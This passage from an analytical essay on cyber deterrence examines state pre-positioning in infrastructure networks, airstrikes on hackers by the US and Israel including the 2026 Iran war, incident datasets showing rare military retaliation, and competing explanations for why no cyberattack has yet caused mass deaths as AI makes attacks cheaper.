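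Stronger punishment would be hard to justify. Pre-positioning does no immediate damage and isn't clearly illegal under international law, though Hurel and Mott note that it might sometimes count as a threat of force. The United States would also be punishing something it reportedly does itself. The New York Times reported in 2019 that US Cyber Command had placed tools inside Russia's power grid.

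A country can also use its hidden access as a deterrent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as a warning. If they were right, China was using the prospect of blackouts to discourage US military intervention, even as the United States relied on the prospect of military action to deter such an attack. Both threats could be working, which would explain why China still has the access but hasn't used it.

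### When states bombed hackers

In August 2015 an American drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for Islamic State in Syria. He had published the personal details of more than a thousand US military and government staff and was recruiting people to carry out attacks. The United States had been bombing Islamic State for a year, and it probably targeted Hussain as much for his recruiting as for his hacking.

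Israel's strike in May 2019 is the usual example of a military response to a cyberattack. On a weekend when militants fired hundreds of rockets from Gaza, the Israeli military said it had stopped an attempted Hamas cyberattack online and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Israel was already bombing hundreds of other targets in Gaza, so striking one more building took little extra effort and added hardly any risk of war. In 2021, it bombed two more Hamas cyber sites, also during a war.

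The largest case came on March 4, 2026, the fifth day of Israel's war with Iran, when Israel bombed a compound in Tehran that it said contained the Revolutionary Guards' "cyber and electronic headquarters". The extent of the damage was unclear (Miller, *Israel says it knocked out Iran’s cyber warfare headquarters*). Israeli officials said they wanted to reduce Iran's ability to carry out cyberattacks during the conflict, not that they were punishing a particular attack (RANE, 2026). Forbes reported that the opening strikes of the war had also killed at least two men accused of running Iranian hacking operations, one of whom controlled the group Handala.

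Bombing Iran seemed to reduce its cyberattacks, but only for a few days. Some security companies saw less hostile activity from Iran at first, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company, guessed that the hackers were sheltering from the strikes, and Iran's own internet shutdown may also have held them back. Then on March 11, the hacking group Handala erased data on devices across Stryker, an American medical device maker. FDD (2026) put the number of devices at 200,000, and The Cipher Brief at nearly 80,000. The Cipher Brief also reported that Iranian hackers had switched to internet connections outside the country's damaged networks.

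The ceasefire of April 7 may have restrained Handala more than the bombing did. Two days earlier, the group had threatened to attack US water, electricity and oil supplies if the United States struck Iran's power grid, as Trump had said it might. Once the ceasefire began, Handala said it had been told to postpone attacks on the United States but would continue against Israel "at full force" (ThreatBeat). Handala often exaggerates, and it may not have been able to carry out its threat. Other groups ignored the ceasefire. Within two weeks, hackers linked to Iran were flooding the websites of the cinema chain Cinemark and the review site Yelp with traffic, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Cyberattacks on US businesses linked to Iran, despite ongoing ceasefire* (2026).

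In all of these cases, the two sides were already fighting. No government is publicly known to have bombed the hackers of a state it was not already fighting.

### Counting the responses

Lists of cyber incidents reduce the risk of drawing conclusions from a few famous cases. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute Dataset, by Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues, contains 429 incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Over much the same period, the Lonergans found no case of a state responding militarily to another state's hacking. Israel's 2019 strike on Hamas doesn't contradict this finding, because Hamas is not a state.

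Even retaliation by hacking is uncommon. Using an earlier version of the data with 272 operations, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that only 89 had drawn a cyber response within a year, and that most of those responses were minor. Cyberattacks do not seem much more likely to draw retaliation during a war. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that 1,841 cyberattacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 had no discernible effect on the fighting on the ground.

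If none of the 429 incidents led to a military response, the true rate of military response to such incidents is probably below about 0.7 percent. (A common rule puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n when there are no cases in n trials.) The earlier example of airstrikes assumed a 30 percent chance of retaliation, which gave the attacker an expected loss of 30 units. At 0.7 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.7 units, below the attacker's gain of 10.

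But most of these incidents were thefts, spying or brief disruptions, which nobody had threatened to answer with military force. Like the Lonergans, Tennant and colleagues attribute this restraint partly to the attacks' temporary effects. The datasets are good evidence that attackers can expect to get away with small attacks, but they provide almost no evidence about large ones. No cyberattack has killed thousands of people, so the datasets cannot show how often such an attack would bring a military response.

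The lists also leave out attacks that victims kept secret and attacks that threats prevented. Hurel and Mott conclude that it remains unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced the number, scale or severity of attacks.

### Why no cyberattack has caused mass deaths

Supporters of military threats can accept all this and still argue that fear of retaliation has kept states from causing mass deaths. Sceptics reply that attackers lacked either the ability or a reason to cause them. The two explanations fit the record so far equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen as AI makes attacks easier.

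| Why there have been no mass deaths | What to expect as AI makes attacks cheaper | What pre-positioning would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers feared military retaliation | Many more small attacks, but states still stop short of killing many people | States could do great damage and choose not to |
| Attackers lacked the ability | Attacks become more severe as skills spread, even in peacetime | Getting into a network is much easier than wrecking what it controls |
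| Attackers lacked a motive | Severe attacks come with wars, whatever the tools cost | States are saving their access until they need it |

Attacks that fell short are the best evidence that attackers lacked ability. The hackers in Kyiv in 2016 apparently meant to damage equipment and failed. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers that prevent explosions and toxic gas releases at a Saudi petrochemical plant. A flaw in their malware shut the plant down safely and exposed them. The United States later sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware. Someone was evidently willing to risk many deaths in peacetime, and the hackers' mistake did more to prevent those deaths than any threat did. But both attacks were in countries without nuclear weapons, so they don't show that Russia would take the same risk in the United States.

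AI could correct mistakes like these. If the attackers' lack of ability was the main protection, a state or group that attempts something similar in the next few years is more likely to succeed.

A lack of ability is a weaker explanation for China's restraint in the Volt Typhoon case, because China had five years of access to some targets and plenty of time to study them. But the access that American agencies described was mostly to ordinary office networks, from which the hackers could have tried to reach the controls, so it does not prove that China could cut a city's power for weeks. China also has obvious reasons to wait, because using the access in peacetime would reveal it, damage trade and achieve nothing over Taiwan. Fear of American military retaliation may be a further reason, as Paul Nakasone's remark to Axios about responses outside cyberspace suggests, but China would have reason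 to hold back even without it.

The case of Iran in 2026 comes closest to distinguishing between the explanations. The United States was bombing Iran, which gave it a motive to attack and meant it had already suffered much of the punishment threatened in conventional deterrence. If fear of airstrikes had been the only thing holding Iran back, its cyberattacks should have become far more destructive once the airstrikes began. Instead, they mostly caused short disruptions. Similarly, on a smaller scale, hackers supporting Iran attacked American banks, defence contractors and oil companies in 2025 after the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites, but did not cause widespread disruption (Ynetnews' *Iranian-backed hackers go to work after US strikes*).

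CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, written early in the 2026 war, reported less Iranian activity than expected, most likely because strikes and the internet shutdown had weakened Iran's capabilities. That supports the view that Iran lacked the ability. But Iran still had something to lose, because the United States could have destroyed its power grid, as Trump had threatened, or used nuclear weapons. A country at war can still be deterred from making the war worse, and the Handala threat suggests that at least some Iranians were thinking about escalation.

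The attacks since then are consistent with every row of the table. As Sabin reported, AI has made industrial equipment easier to understand, and suspected Iranian attacks have become more frequent. These attacks have not yet become much more severe. Supporters of military threats would expect severity to stay low, while those who emphasize the limits of attackers' abilities would say that AI has not yet supplied the hardest skills.

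Comparing different kinds of attackers would be more informative. Suppose AI gives states, criminal gangs and terrorist groups similar ability to disable a regional grid. If military threats protect the grid, groups with no territory to bomb should be the first to cause a disaster, and states should hold back even when they are clearly able to attack. If lack of ability was the main limit, severe attacks should begin soon after the tools spread, from any attacker with a motive, including states at peace with their victims. Governments could look for signs of restraint before anyone dies, by recording how far intruders got and whether they stopped by choice. Hackers who prove they can operate a power station's controls and then leave them alone are much better evidence of restraint than hackers who never get past the office network.
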